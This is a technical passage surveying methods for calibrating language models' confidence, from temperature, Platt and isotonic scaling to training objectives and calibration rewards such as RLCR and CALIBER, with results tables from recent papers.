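The earlier model is 90% confident in every answer it gives on two-option questions, but gets 70% right on familiar inputs and 50% on shifted ones. A confidence of 90% corresponds to a logit difference of 2.20, and 70% to 0.85, so a temperature of 2.20/0.85, or about 2.6, makes the model's confidence match its accuracy on familiar inputs.

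| | Familiar, before | Familiar, after | Shifted, before | Shifted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 90% | 70% | 90% | 70% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Confidence minus accuracy | 20 points | 0 points | 40 points | 20 points |
| Entropy per answer | 0.33 nats | 0.61 nats | 0.33 nats | 0.61 nats |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Log loss | 0.76 nats | 0.61 nats | 1.20 nats | 0.78 nats |

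The model is now calibrated on familiar inputs but still 20 points overconfident on shifted ones. Fitting on an equal mix of both would give a temperature of about 5.4 and a confidence of 60%, which is 10 points too low on familiar inputs and 10 points too high on shifted ones. The model had the same confidence in both cases, so no rule based only on this confidence can treat them differently.

These figures assume that the model always gives its top answer. If it sampled its answers, the fitted temperature would lower its accuracy on familiar inputs from 66% to 58%. A developer who only wants better-calibrated confidence should therefore use that temperature when reporting probabilities but not when generating answers.

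### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Temperature scaling normally works on logits. Two other common methods can correct any confidence score $s$, including a stated percentage. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve to a record of which answers were right:

$$\hat{c} = \sigma(a s + b)$$

The constant $b$ shifts all the confidences up or down, and $a$ controls how strongly they depend on the score.

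Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of being right. It sorts the answers by score and starts with each one as its own block. It then merges neighboring blocks wherever the lower-scoring block has a higher share of right answers. Suppose five answers, from the lowest score to the highest, are wrong, right, wrong, right and right. The second and third merge, and the fitted confidences are 0%, 50%, 50%, 100% and 100%. The method can fit a curve of any rising shape, but a small sample can produce extreme values such as the 0% and 100% here.

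In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) applied all three methods to Llama-3.3-70B. Each substantially reduced calibration error, and combining them with fine-tuning often helped further.

Isotonic regression preserves the ranking of answers by confidence, except that it can create ties. Platt scaling also preserves the ranking when $a$ is positive. Temperature scaling can change the ranking when there are more than two options. Suppose a model gives 60% to its answer on each of two questions, where the first question has one alternative answer and the second has a hundred equally likely alternatives. A temperature of 2 lowers the first answer's probability to 55% and the second's to 11%.

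### Skill beyond a constant guess

After temperature scaling, the model in the example is perfectly calibrated on familiar inputs, yet it gives every answer 70%. Its Brier score of 0.21 is what anyone would get by always guessing the model's overall accuracy. The Brier skill score measures improvement over that guess. For an accuracy of $a$,

$$\text{BSS} = 1 - \frac{\text{BS}}{a(1-a)}$$

A score of 0 means no improvement, 1 is perfect, and a negative score is worse than the constant guess. If a confidence $\hat{c}$ is calibrated, its Brier score is $a(1-a) - \text{Var}(\hat{c})$, so

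$$\text{BSS} = \frac{\text{Var}(\hat{c})}{a(1-a)}$$

Calibrated confidence is therefore informative only to the extent that it varies between answers. If a model assigns 60% confidence to half its answers and 80% to the other half, and both figures match its accuracy, its skill is only 0.05.

Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, had four open code models with 7 to 8 billion parameters write Python programs and ran each program against tests. They then fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression on 80% of the programs and applied them to the held-out 20%, rotating until every program had been held out once.

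CodeLlama passed only 6.6% of the tasks in BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 problems that rely heavily on software libraries. Its average token probability was 94.3% for passing programs and 95.6% for failing ones. Platt scaling cut the Brier score of this confidence from 0.856 to 0.061, but always guessing 6.6% would score about the same, so the skill score was only 0.001. A calibrated confidence with so little skill typically varies by less than one percentage point from program to program.

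The other models gave similar results. Across all models and confidence measures, the best skill score was 0.017 on BigCodeBench and 0.041 on MBPP+, a set of 378 introductory problems. The BigCodeBench score came from CodeLlama, using the average probability of its least confident tokens, which was higher in failing programs than in passing ones. Platt scaling can use this reversed signal by making the coefficient $a$ negative. Isotonic regression, which can't reverse the signal, had a skill score of –0.001 on the same measure.

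A confidence score can be useful even when its average skill is low. On MBPP+, CodeLlama's skill after Platt scaling was also 0.001, but 65.8% of the programs in its top 10% by confidence passed, compared with 46.0% of all its programs. On BigCodeBench, none of the programs in its top 10% passed.

### Temperatures fitted on other data

Earlier work on images found that a temperature chosen on familiar data lowers confidence too little under a severe shift. In language models, a temperature chosen on the wrong data can even worsen calibration. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* on four preference-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and other subjects. They recalibrated the models either on questions of the same kind or on Alpaca, a general set of instructions with written responses.

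The paper also proposes a method called CALM, which fine-tunes the model and learns a separate scale $\tau_y$ and shift $l_y$ for every token $y$ in the vocabulary:

$$p(y \mid x) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{z_y}{\tau_y} + l_y\right)$$

CALM uses bilevel optimisation, which nests one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem trains the model's weights with cross-entropy on example answers. The outer problem raises output entropy on held-out inputs and needs no answers for them. The inner problem limits how far entropy can rise, because the weights must still fit the training answers. Solving the inner problem fully at every step would take too much compute, so CALM trains a temporary copy of the model for 20 steps and penalises updates that leave the main model with a higher training loss than the copy.

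The table shows each fitted temperature and the resulting ECE. For CALM with Alpaca, it gives the mean of three runs.

| | Llama 3.1 | Vicuna | OLMo 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, no recalibration | 0.178 | 0.058 | 0.112 | 0.335 |
| Temperature from similar questions | 2.18 | 1.42 | 1.98 | 6.44 |
| ECE with that temperature | 0.022 | 0.029 | 0.059 | 0.056 |
| Temperature from Alpaca | 0.53 | 0.85 | 1.48 | 2.00 |
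| ECE with that temperature | 0.251 | 0.095 | 0.061 | 0.274 |
| ECE, CALM with similar questions | 0.175 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.253 |
| ECE, CALM with Alpaca | 0.110 | 0.040 | 0.089 | 0.149 |

When fitted on questions similar to the test questions, temperature scaling beat CALM on all four models. When fitted on Alpaca, it made two models worse than no recalibration. Llama's fitted temperature was 0.53, which raised the confidence of a model that was already overconfident on the test. The change of format probably contributed, since Alpaca's written responses are very different from the letter of a multiple-choice option.

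When trained on Alpaca, CALM had a lower ECE than temperature scaling on every model except OLMo 2. But its results varied greatly between runs for Llama and Mistral, with standard deviations of 0.085 and 0.121. It also changed the models' answers, because scaling each token separately can alter how the tokens rank. Mistral's calibration improved greatly, but its accuracy fell from 59.8% to about 51%. In one test on Mistral, Jin and colleagues instead used a single scale and shift for all tokens. Accuracy stayed at 59.9%, but ECE was 0.314.

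CALM's advantage under shift may also be overstated. For each model, the researchers chose the learning rates that gave the lowest ECE among those that kept at least 80% of the original accuracy. The ECE values they list for this selection match their single-run test results, so they appear to have chosen the settings on the test itself. They report no Brier score or AUROC for these questions, so it is unclear whether CALM's confidence is more informative or only lower.

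The researchers also tested CALM on questions with free-text answers, training on PopQA and testing on TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions. They measured confidence by sampling 20 answers and taking the share that agreed in meaning. Average ECE over the four models fell from 0.085 to 0.067. Nearly all the improvement came from Vicuna and Mistral.

### Agreement between sampled answers

Correct answers for a new domain can be expensive to collect. One method that does not need them is to present the model's answer as if it were the user's, but much of the effect is to lower confidence in general. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* instead uses agreement between a model's own answers as a substitute for correctness.

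Let $S$ be the chance that a second sampled response gives the same answer as the first. Estimating $S$ for a single question would take many samples, but the method, BASC, draws only one more response and records $B = 1$ if the answers agree and $B = 0$ if they don't. This observation is noisy but correct on average. Over many questions with the same confidence score $U$,

$$\mathbb{E}[B \mid U] = \mathbb{E}[S \mid U]$$

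Isotonic regression on $U$ and $B$ estimates how often the model's responses agree with each other at each level of confidence. Once the curve is fitted, a new question needs only one response.

One version of BASC uses the average token probability as $U$. Another uses the output of a small classifier trained to predict agreement from the model's internal activations. The researchers tested both on nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using mathematics problems and factual questions. They fitted the method on one group of languages, mathematics benchmark or question set and tested it on another. The table gives average ECE under these shifts.

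| | Language | Mathematics | Factual questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, no recalibration | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 | 0.175 |
| BASC on token probability | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 | 0.134 |
| BASC with a trained classifier | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 | 0.110 |
| Agreement among 100 new responses | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 | 0.074 |

Rescaling token probability gave a lower ECE than the other version, 0.069 compared with 0.083, when calibration and test questions came from the same source. Under shift, the other version had the lower ECE, and in mathematics the rescaled probability did worse than the original. Like a fitted temperature, the relation between token probability and agreement doesn't always carry over to another dataset. The activations apparently contain information that transfers better.

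Agreement also sets a limit on what the method can achieve, because a model can repeat the same wrong answer. If $Z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the calibration gap at a given confidence $\hat{c}$ satisfies

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[Z \mid \hat{c}] - \hat{c}\big| \le \big|\mathbb{E}[S \mid \hat{c}] - \hat{c}\big| + \big|\mathbb{E}[Z - S \mid \hat{c}]\big|$$

More calibration questions shrink the first term but not the second, which is the difference between correctness and agreement. The bound on the first term holds only without input shift, and it falls roughly as $n^{-1/6}$, so halving it takes about 64 times as many questions. On factual questions, even 100 new responses gave an ECE of 0.141, close to BASC's 0.157. Most of the remaining error there probably comes from wrong answers that the model repeats.

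Even without a shift, BASC improves only modestly on always guessing the model's accuracy. Across 36 combinations of model and dataset, that constant guess would give an average Brier score of 0.170. The classifier version of BASC scored 0.162 when trained on two responses per question, and the token-probability version 0.167. Agreement among 100 responses scored 0.125, so repeated sampling provides much more information than either version recovers from a single response. Unlike BASC, however, the constant guess requires labels to find the model's accuracy.

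### Adapting while the model is in use

A correction fitted in advance can't respond to a shift that comes later. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) presents SECL, a method that keeps training the model as questions arrive. SECL adjusts the model's stated confidence, which the model gives as a digit from 0 to 9, each representing one of ten equal ranges of probability. It averages over the ten digits, weighted by their probabilities, to get a single value $c$.

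The training target comes from a self-check. SECL asks the original model whether its answer is true, asks the same about several alternative answers, and converts the probabilities of "True" into a relative confidence $c^*$. The comparison matters because models tend to call any answer true. If $c$ and $c^*$ are more than one range apart, SECL updates a small set of LoRA weights towards

$$\hat{c} = c + 0.5 \cdot \text{clip}(c^* - c,\, -0.15,\, 0.15)$$

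The clip function limits the difference to 15 percentage points, so no single target is more than 7.5 points from the current confidence.

To save computation, SECL trains only in bursts of 50 questions. A detector adds up how far the model's token entropy exceeds its running average and starts a burst when the total passes a threshold. Because the detector responds only to rising entropy, it may miss a shift if the model stays just as certain on unfamiliar inputs, as networks trained on digits often did when shown letters.

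Hedna and colleagues gave four small models a stream of 2,000 questions, 500 each on school mathematics, general knowledge, school science and common misconceptions. They also ran the stream with the subjects in reverse order. The last row shows the Brier score from using the model's accuracy as the confidence for every answer.

| | Llama 3.2-3B | Llama 3.1-8B | Gemma 2-2B | Phi 3.5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
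| ECE without SECL | 0.170 | 0.225 | 0.256 | 0.251 |
| ECE with SECL | 0.050 | 0.083 | 0.056 | 0.110 |
| ECE with SECL, reverse order | 0.068 | 0.189 | 0.149 | 0.173 |
| AUROC without SECL | 0.510 | 0.684 | 0.558 | 0.600 |
| AUROC with SECL | 0.587 | 0.643 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| Brier score with SECL | 0.241 | 0.222 | 0.254 | 0.251 |
| Brier score of a constant guess | 0.244 | 0.229 | 0.250 | 0.223 |

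SECL reduced ECE by 56% to 78% in the original order but only 16% to 60% in the reverse order, and accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. The ranking of answers got worse in three of the four models. SECL's Brier score was slightly better than that of a constant guess for the two Llama models, slightly worse for Gemma and clearly worse for Phi. Most of the fall in ECE therefore came from bringing confidence closer to overall accuracy, not from identifying which answers were wrong.

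Ordinary temperature scaling had the same weakness on these models. For Llama 3.2-3B, the best temperature for stated confidence was 17.6, which put every confidence between 44% and 56%. ECE was 0.047, about the same as with SECL, but AUROC was only 0.504, close to chance. The self-check ranked answers better, with an AUROC between 0.650 and 0.718 across the four models. SECL had a lower ECE than the self-check it was trained on, but lost much of the self-check's information about which answers were correct.

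SECL is also sensitive to the choice of training signal. When the researchers replaced the self-check with agreement among ten sampled answers, Llama 3.2-3B's ECE rose to 0.432, far worse than without adaptation. They attribute this to overconfidence in the agreement signal. But agreement had an ECE of only 0.093 on the same model when used directly as a confidence, so the way SECL learns from the signal must also have contributed.

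### Labels and computation

The methods differ greatly in what they require:

| | Correct answers needed | Computation in advance | Computation for each new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Yes, ideally from the domain where the model will be used | Under a minute once the answers exist | Almost none |
| Platt scaling and isotonic regression | Yes; for code, the results of running tests | Very little once the answers exist | Almost none |
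| BASC | No | Two responses to each of 400 questions | One ordinary response |
| SECL | Not for its updates | None | 1.8 to 4.6 times the cost of stating a confidence |
| CALM | Yes, for fine-tuning, but not from the new domain | About two hours on one data-centre GPU | Almost none |

SECL and CALM may need more labelled data than this suggests. SECL sets its self-check's temperature separately for each model, using the tested value with the lowest ECE, and calculating ECE requires correct answers. For Llama 3.2-3B, a poor choice raised the self-check's ECE from 0.065 to as much as 0.247. Developers also need labels to tell whether the self-check is better than stated confidence. For Qwen2.5-3B it was worse, and SECL brought no improvement. CALM's learning rates need a similar check against correct answers. BASC used the same settings for every model and dataset, so its results show more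 directly what recalibration can achieve without labels.

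## Training objectives that limit confidence

Recalibration corrects a model's confidence after training but does not change the objective that causes the overconfidence. Cross-entropy keeps rewarding larger logits on examples the model already gets right, and a right-or-wrong reward is no higher when the model's confidence is well calibrated. Researchers have tried changing both objectives. Direct coverage optimisation limits confidence to make repeated sampling more effective, but most of the other changes are meant to improve calibration.

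### Three regularisers and their gradients

The confidence penalty of Pereyra and colleagues subtracts a multiple of the output entropy from the loss:

$$\ell = -\ln q_y - \beta H(q), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i} = q_i - t_i + \beta\, q_i\,(\ln q_i + H)$$

As before, $q_i$ is the predicted probability of option $i$, and $t_i$ is 1 for the label and 0 otherwise. The extra term lowers the logits of unusually likely options and raises the rest. It applies to ordinary training examples, unlike the entropy terms in the study of damaged inputs.

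Label smoothing changes the target instead. It takes a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability from the label and spreads it equally over all $K$ options:

$$s_i = (1-\varepsilon)\,t_i + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i} = q_i - s_i$$

Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy loss by a factor that shrinks as the label's probability rises. Mukhoti and colleagues showed that this rescales the ordinary gradient:

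$$\ell = -(1-q_y)^\gamma \ln q_y, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i} = g\,(q_i - t_i)$$

$$g = (1-q_y)^\gamma - \gamma\, q_y (1-q_y)^{\gamma-1} \ln q_y$$

The table shows how hard each loss pushes up the label's logit on a training example with four options, where the model ranks the label first and divides the remaining probability equally among the other three. The settings are $\beta = 0.25$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 3$. A negative number means the loss pushes the logit down.

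| | At 50% confidence | At 90% | At 99% | Push reaches zero at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 100% only |
| Confidence penalty | 0.431 | 0.026 | –0.004 | 95.6% |
| Label smoothing | 0.425 | 0.025 | –0.065 | 92.5% |
| Focal loss | 0.192 | 0.0004 | 0.00000004 | 100% only |

The confidence penalty and label smoothing both limit how far the label's logit rises above the others, to 4.2 with the penalty and 3.6 with smoothing. The penalty's limit depends heavily on its weight, $\beta$. In this example, confidence would stop rising at 99.99% with $\beta = 0.1$ and at 62% with $\beta = 1$. Focal loss sets no limit because, as Mukhoti and colleagues note, it is still lowest on a one-hot target when confidence is 100%. However, its gradient becomes so small that training ends long before the logits get very large.

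All three losses bias predictions towards low confidence, even with unlimited data. If one answer to a two-option question is right 90% of the time, cross-entropy is lowest at a prediction of 90%. With the settings above, label smoothing is lowest at 86%, the confidence penalty at 84% and focal loss at 65%. The three losses therefore improve calibration only when this bias roughly cancels the overconfidence that comes from fitting individual labels.

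Focal loss improved calibration on one text dataset and worsened it on another when Mukhoti and colleagues trained small classifiers with $\gamma = 3$. Expected calibration error fell from 0.179 to 0.087 on newsgroup posts but rose from 0.074 to 0.161 on film-review sentences. The best temperature for the film-review model was 0.5, which means that the model was underconfident.

Training for higher entropy can also improve a model's predicted probabilities. Pereyra and colleagues trained a recurrent language model on Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text, and measured perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average log loss per word. Penalizing low-entropy outputs lowered test perplexity from 78.4 to 74.7, a drop in log loss of about 0.05 nats per word. Label smoothing lowered perplexity to 76.6.

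The choice of regulariser strongly affected how well entropy identified unfamiliar images in experiments by Mukhoti and colleagues. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and used entropy to detect photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the training classes. For one network, the detection AUROC was 0.97 with focal loss, 0.69 with label smoothing and 0.62 with cross-entropy. For another, label smoothing lowered it from 0.97 to 0.85. These figures measure whether entropy rises on unfamiliar inputs, not accuracy on them.

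### Label smoothing in fine-tuned language models

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, fine-tuned three open models on three instruction datasets, with and without label smoothing at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects (MMLU), everyday situations (HellaSwag) and elementary science (ARC-Easy). These questions differ from the instruction data, so the tests involve some input shift.

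Smoothing lowered ECE in all 27 combinations of model, dataset and test, from an average of 0.116 to 0.047. Accuracy rose or fell by at most 1.1 percentage points. ECE fell most for the most overconfident model, Gemma2-2B tuned on OpenHermes, from 0.353 to 0.016 on MMLU. The HellaSwag results for two different models are identical to the last digit, so one set is probably a copying error. The comparison doesn't include AUROC, so it is unclear whether smoothing made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

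The benefit was smaller in some small models. Among three Llama 3 models, smoothing clearly helped the one with 8 billion parameters but did less for the one with 3 billion and less still for the one with 1 billion. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a lower limit on entropy. A model computes its logits from a vector $h$ whose length is the hidden size $D$, and if the entries of $h$ and the output weights $C$ are bounded, so are the logits:

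$$\lVert C^\top h \rVert \le \rho \sqrt{D}$$

Here $\rho$ combines the two bounds. The largest possible gap between one logit and all the others is then about $\rho\sqrt{D}$. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, confidence can be no higher than

$$q_{\max} \approx \frac{1}{1 + (V-1)\,e^{-\rho\sqrt{D}}}$$

If the largest possible gap between logits is 12, for example, maximum confidence is 84% with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 39% with 256,000. A smaller hidden size narrows the gap and lowers maximum confidence further. Label smoothing only reduces confidence, so it has little to correct in a model that cannot become very confident.

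Dividing the logits by a temperature below 1 widens the gap again. At a temperature of 0.8, a gap of 12 becomes 15, and maximum confidence with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens rises to 93%. The model can then become overconfident, which smoothing can correct, but this doesn't necessarily leave the model better calibrated than it was at the start.

Huang and colleagues make the same argument for logit capping, which passes each logit through a function such as $c \tanh(z/c)$ to keep it between $-c$ and $c$. Their evidence is that smoothing had a large effect on Gemma2-2B, which caps its logits, and a small one on the earlier Gemma-2B, which has a similarly large vocabulary. This explanation is doubtful because a cap makes logits smaller, which raises the minimum entropy of a given network, and because the two models differ in other ways. The comparison does establish that a small model with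 a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens can be severely overconfident.

### Selective penalties under shift

CogCalib applies a regulariser only to questions that the model already knows, which avoids the loss of accuracy that comes from applying it to every question. The best regulariser depended on the test. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on the elementary science questions of OpenBookQA, label smoothing gave a lower ECE on similar questions (0.025) than the confidence penalty did (0.073). On four unfamiliar subjects (business, culture, history and psychology), the confidence penalty did better, with an average ECE of 0.058, compared with 0.117 for label smoothing and 0.197 for ordinary fine-tuning.

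One possible reason is that the penalty left the model underconfident on familiar questions. A drop in accuracy on harder subjects would then bring accuracy closer to confidence.

### Holding a model near its early predictions

Xie and colleagues found that calibration error reaches its minimum early in fine-tuning. Stopping at that point would lose some accuracy. Their method, EUA-Cal, therefore continues training but keeps the model's predictions close to its early ones.

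EUA-Cal first trains the model with cross-entropy up to an epoch chosen on validation data, then freezes a copy. This copy supplies two targets for each training example. The first, $p^{\text{early}}$, is the copy's predicted distribution. The second, $p^{\text{proto}}$, comes from the copy's features, the internal vectors that its last layer turns into logits. For each answer class, EUA-Cal averages the features of that class's training examples, giving more weight to examples where the copy was more confident in the label. It then measures how similar each example's features are to these averages and converts the similarities into probabilities with a softmax. An example that lies between two classes gets a target spread across both.

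The full loss adds the divergence of the current prediction $q$ from both targets:

$$\ell = -\ln q_y + \alpha\, \text{KL}(p^{\text{early}} \| q) + \beta\, \text{KL}(p^{\text{proto}} \| q)$$

Its gradient on a logit is $(q_i - t_i) + \alpha(q_i - p^{\text{early}}_i) + \beta(q_i - p^{\text{proto}}_i)$, which is zero when

$$q_i = \frac{t_i + \alpha\, p^{\text{early}}_i + \beta\, p^{\text{proto}}_i}{1 + \alpha + \beta}$$

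EUA-Cal therefore works like label smoothing, except that it sets a separate target confidence for each question, whereas ordinary label smoothing uses the same one for every question. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.2$, confidence in the label settles at 89% if both early targets give the label a probability of 60%, and at 99% if both give it 95%.

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy and tested it on harder science questions (ARC-Challenge), other science questions (SciQ) and common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA). The table includes IB-EDL, an earlier method that trains a model to estimate the evidence for each answer option and suppresses excessive evidence.

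| | ARC-Challenge: ECE | ARC-Challenge: accuracy | SciQ: ECE | SciQ: accuracy | CommonsenseQA: ECE | CommonsenseQA: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.183 | 79.8% | 0.067 | 92.4% | 0.254 | 72.1% |
| Label smoothing | 0.187 | 76.2% | 0.050 | 90.9% | 0.218 | 72.2% |
| Focal loss | 0.163 | 77.0% | 0.055 | 91.0% | 0.195 | 72.9% |
| IB-EDL | 0.111 | 79.8% | 0.032 | 92.4% | 0.161 | 72.2% |
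| EUA-Cal | 0.093 | 77.6% | 0.025 | 92.2% | 0.125 | 73.1% |

EUA-Cal cut ECE by about half or more on all three tests. Its accuracy fell by 2.2 points on ARC-Challenge, well beyond the variation between runs, but the accuracy differences on the other two tests were about as large as that variation. On ARC-Challenge, IB-EDL had a slightly higher ECE than EUA-Cal but kept its accuracy, so it may be the better choice there.

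Label smoothing did much worse than in Huang and colleagues' experiments. On ARC-Challenge it lowered accuracy by 3.6 points and did not improve calibration. Its success after training on broad instruction data evidently doesn't carry over to a model tuned on one narrow set of questions.

Calibration still deteriorated under shift. On ARC-Easy itself, EUA-Cal had an ECE of 0.017 and an accuracy of 92.7%, compared with 0.065 and 92.8% for cross-entropy. Moving to ARC-Challenge raised ECE by 0.076 with EUA-Cal and by 0.117 without it.

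Calibration depends on when the frozen copy is taken. When Xie and colleagues used a later model with higher validation accuracy as the frozen copy, ECE on ARC-Easy was 0.066, no better than with cross-entropy. They measured this only on familiar questions.

### A reward for honest confidence

In reinforcement learning, controls on entropy can keep a model's answers varied, but they don't tie its confidence to its accuracy. A reward can do this directly if the model states its confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared error of the stated confidence from the usual reward for a right answer. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). With $Z = 1$ for a right answer, $Z = 0$ for a wrong one and $\hat{c}$ for the stated confidence, the reward is

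$$R = Z - (\hat{c} - Z)^2$$

The proof that honesty pays is short. Suppose an answer has a probability $p$ of being right. The expected squared error is

$$p(1-\hat{c})^2 + (1-p)\hat{c}^2 = (\hat{c} - p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Subtracting this from $p$, the expected value of $Z$, gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (\hat{c} - p)^2$$

For any given answer, the reward is highest when $\hat{c} = p$. This maximum is $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the best policy also chooses the answer most likely to be right.

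The second step would fail with some other scoring rules. If the calibration term were the log-likelihood, a model that stated its true probability $p$ of being right would get an expected reward of $p$ minus the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $p$, which is –0.19 when $p$ is 50%. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would get zero, which is better than the expected reward for any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues show that a bounded scoring rule avoids this problem if the reward for correctness is large enough.

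RLCR doesn't need high output entropy. Its best policy gives the same answer every time and states an honest confidence in it.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions about supplied paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs needed for the answers. In a separate experiment, they trained it on mathematics. The table gives averages over six other question sets for the first experiment and five for the second. The classifier is another language model, fine-tuned to predict whether the first model's answers are right.

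| | HotpotQA training: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Maths training: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| The same, with a classifier | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 | 52.5% | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| RLCR after fine-tuning | – | – | – | 43.8% | 0.18 | 0.66 |

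On these shifted tasks, RLCR improved both calibration and ranking. Accuracy was 2.3 points higher than with the right-or-wrong reward after training on HotpotQA and 1.6 points lower after training on mathematics. The best-calibrated version started with supervised fine-tuning on 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. Its accuracy on the shifted tasks was 8.7 points lower than with the right-or-wrong reward, though on mathematics itself the two differed by less than one point.

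Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the extra reasoning about uncertainty. When the HotpotQA model answered without that reasoning, its ECE on the shifted tasks rose only from 0.21 to 0.26. Asking the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to reason about uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.46 to 0.39.

An ECE of 0.21 is still large compared with the 0.03 that RLCR reached on HotpotQA questions like those in training. On unfamiliar questions, RLCR's confidences in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%.

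### Confidence before and after reasoning

A reasoning model has less information before it starts on a problem than after it has an answer. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) therefore ask the model for its confidence at both points and train each estimate on a different target. The first target is the share of sampled responses to the problem that are right, and the second is whether the particular response is right. The squared error of each estimate lowers the reward, which also includes the usual credit for a right answer and some for correct formatting.

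The choice of target for the final confidence matters most. If that target were the group's success rate, the best policy would state the same confidence for right and wrong responses to the same problem. For the first confidence, single outcomes and the group's success rate have the same average, so using single outcomes would only add noise.

Finlay and colleagues trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems, then tested the models' final confidence on graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). They used the same setup for RLCR and the right-or-wrong reward.

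| | GPQA: ECE | GPQA: accuracy | TriviaQA: ECE | TriviaQA: accuracy | SimpleQA: ECE | SimpleQA: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, right-or-wrong reward | 0.609 | 38.6% | 0.317 | 64.5% | 0.789 | 4.9% |
| 7B, RLCR | 0.149 | 38.7% | 0.161 | 63.6% | 0.546 | 4.9% |
| 7B, CALIBER | 0.093 | 38.2% | 0.082 | 63.0% | 0.296 | 5.0% |
| 30B, right-or-wrong reward | 0.400 | 59.9% | 0.418 | 57.4% | 0.942 | 5.1% |
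| 30B, RLCR | 0.130 | 42.8% | 0.144 | 56.2% | 0.437 | 4.9% |
| 30B, CALIBER | 0.025 | 58.0% | 0.111 | 57.0% | 0.399 | 4.9% |

CALIBER had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than RLCR in every comparison, and its accuracy stayed within two points of that achieved with the right-or-wrong reward. RLCR lowered the larger model's accuracy by 17 points on GPQA but by less than one point on mathematics, so testing only on familiar problems would not have revealed the larger drop.

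How well confidence predicted correctness varied by model and benchmark. The larger model's AUROC was 0.73 on GPQA and 0.86 on TriviaQA, and its Brier scores were clearly better than it would have got by always stating its average accuracy. The smaller model's Brier score on GPQA was 0.246, slightly worse than the 0.236 from that constant guess. Both models remained badly overconfident on SimpleQA. The larger one was right 5% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.214, while always stating 5% would have scored 0.047.

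Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two targets. ECE rose on all three shifted tests for both models. For the larger model on GPQA, it rose from 0.025 to 0.143. The smaller model's ECE on mathematics changed little, so the choice of targets affected ECE more consistently under shift.

### Confidence values that the model rarely tries

CALIBER needed a warm-up stage that trained only the first confidence. Without it, the model's estimates collapsed early to a few values and never recovered. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that this is a general weakness of such rewards. Before reinforcement learning, fewer than 5% of the responses sampled from each of three open models had a stated confidence below 50%.

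Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model samples. The gradient on a confidence value's logit is the value's probability multiplied by its advantage, so the gradient is small for a value the model rarely states. Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the model states 90% confidence in 99 cases out of 100 and 40% in the other. The gradient on the logit for 40% is only 0.0025. If the model stated each value half the time, the gradient would be 0.0625, about 25 times as large.

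When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell during training but AUROC did not rise. The model mainly moved probability between a few common confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. Averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks, however, AUROC was 0.72 before training and 0.82 after.

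Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a fine-tuning stage before reinforcement learning. It samples 50 responses to each question. The target confidence for each response combines the question's success rate with whether that response is correct, as in decoupled calibration policy optimisation, but CalibSFT weights the two equally. It then selects equal numbers of responses for each target value, so that the model learns to use the whole range. The model learns the stated confidence from all the responses but the reasoning only from the correct ones.

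The table shows averages over eight question sets outside mathematics.

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 43.9% | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| CalibSFT alone | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |

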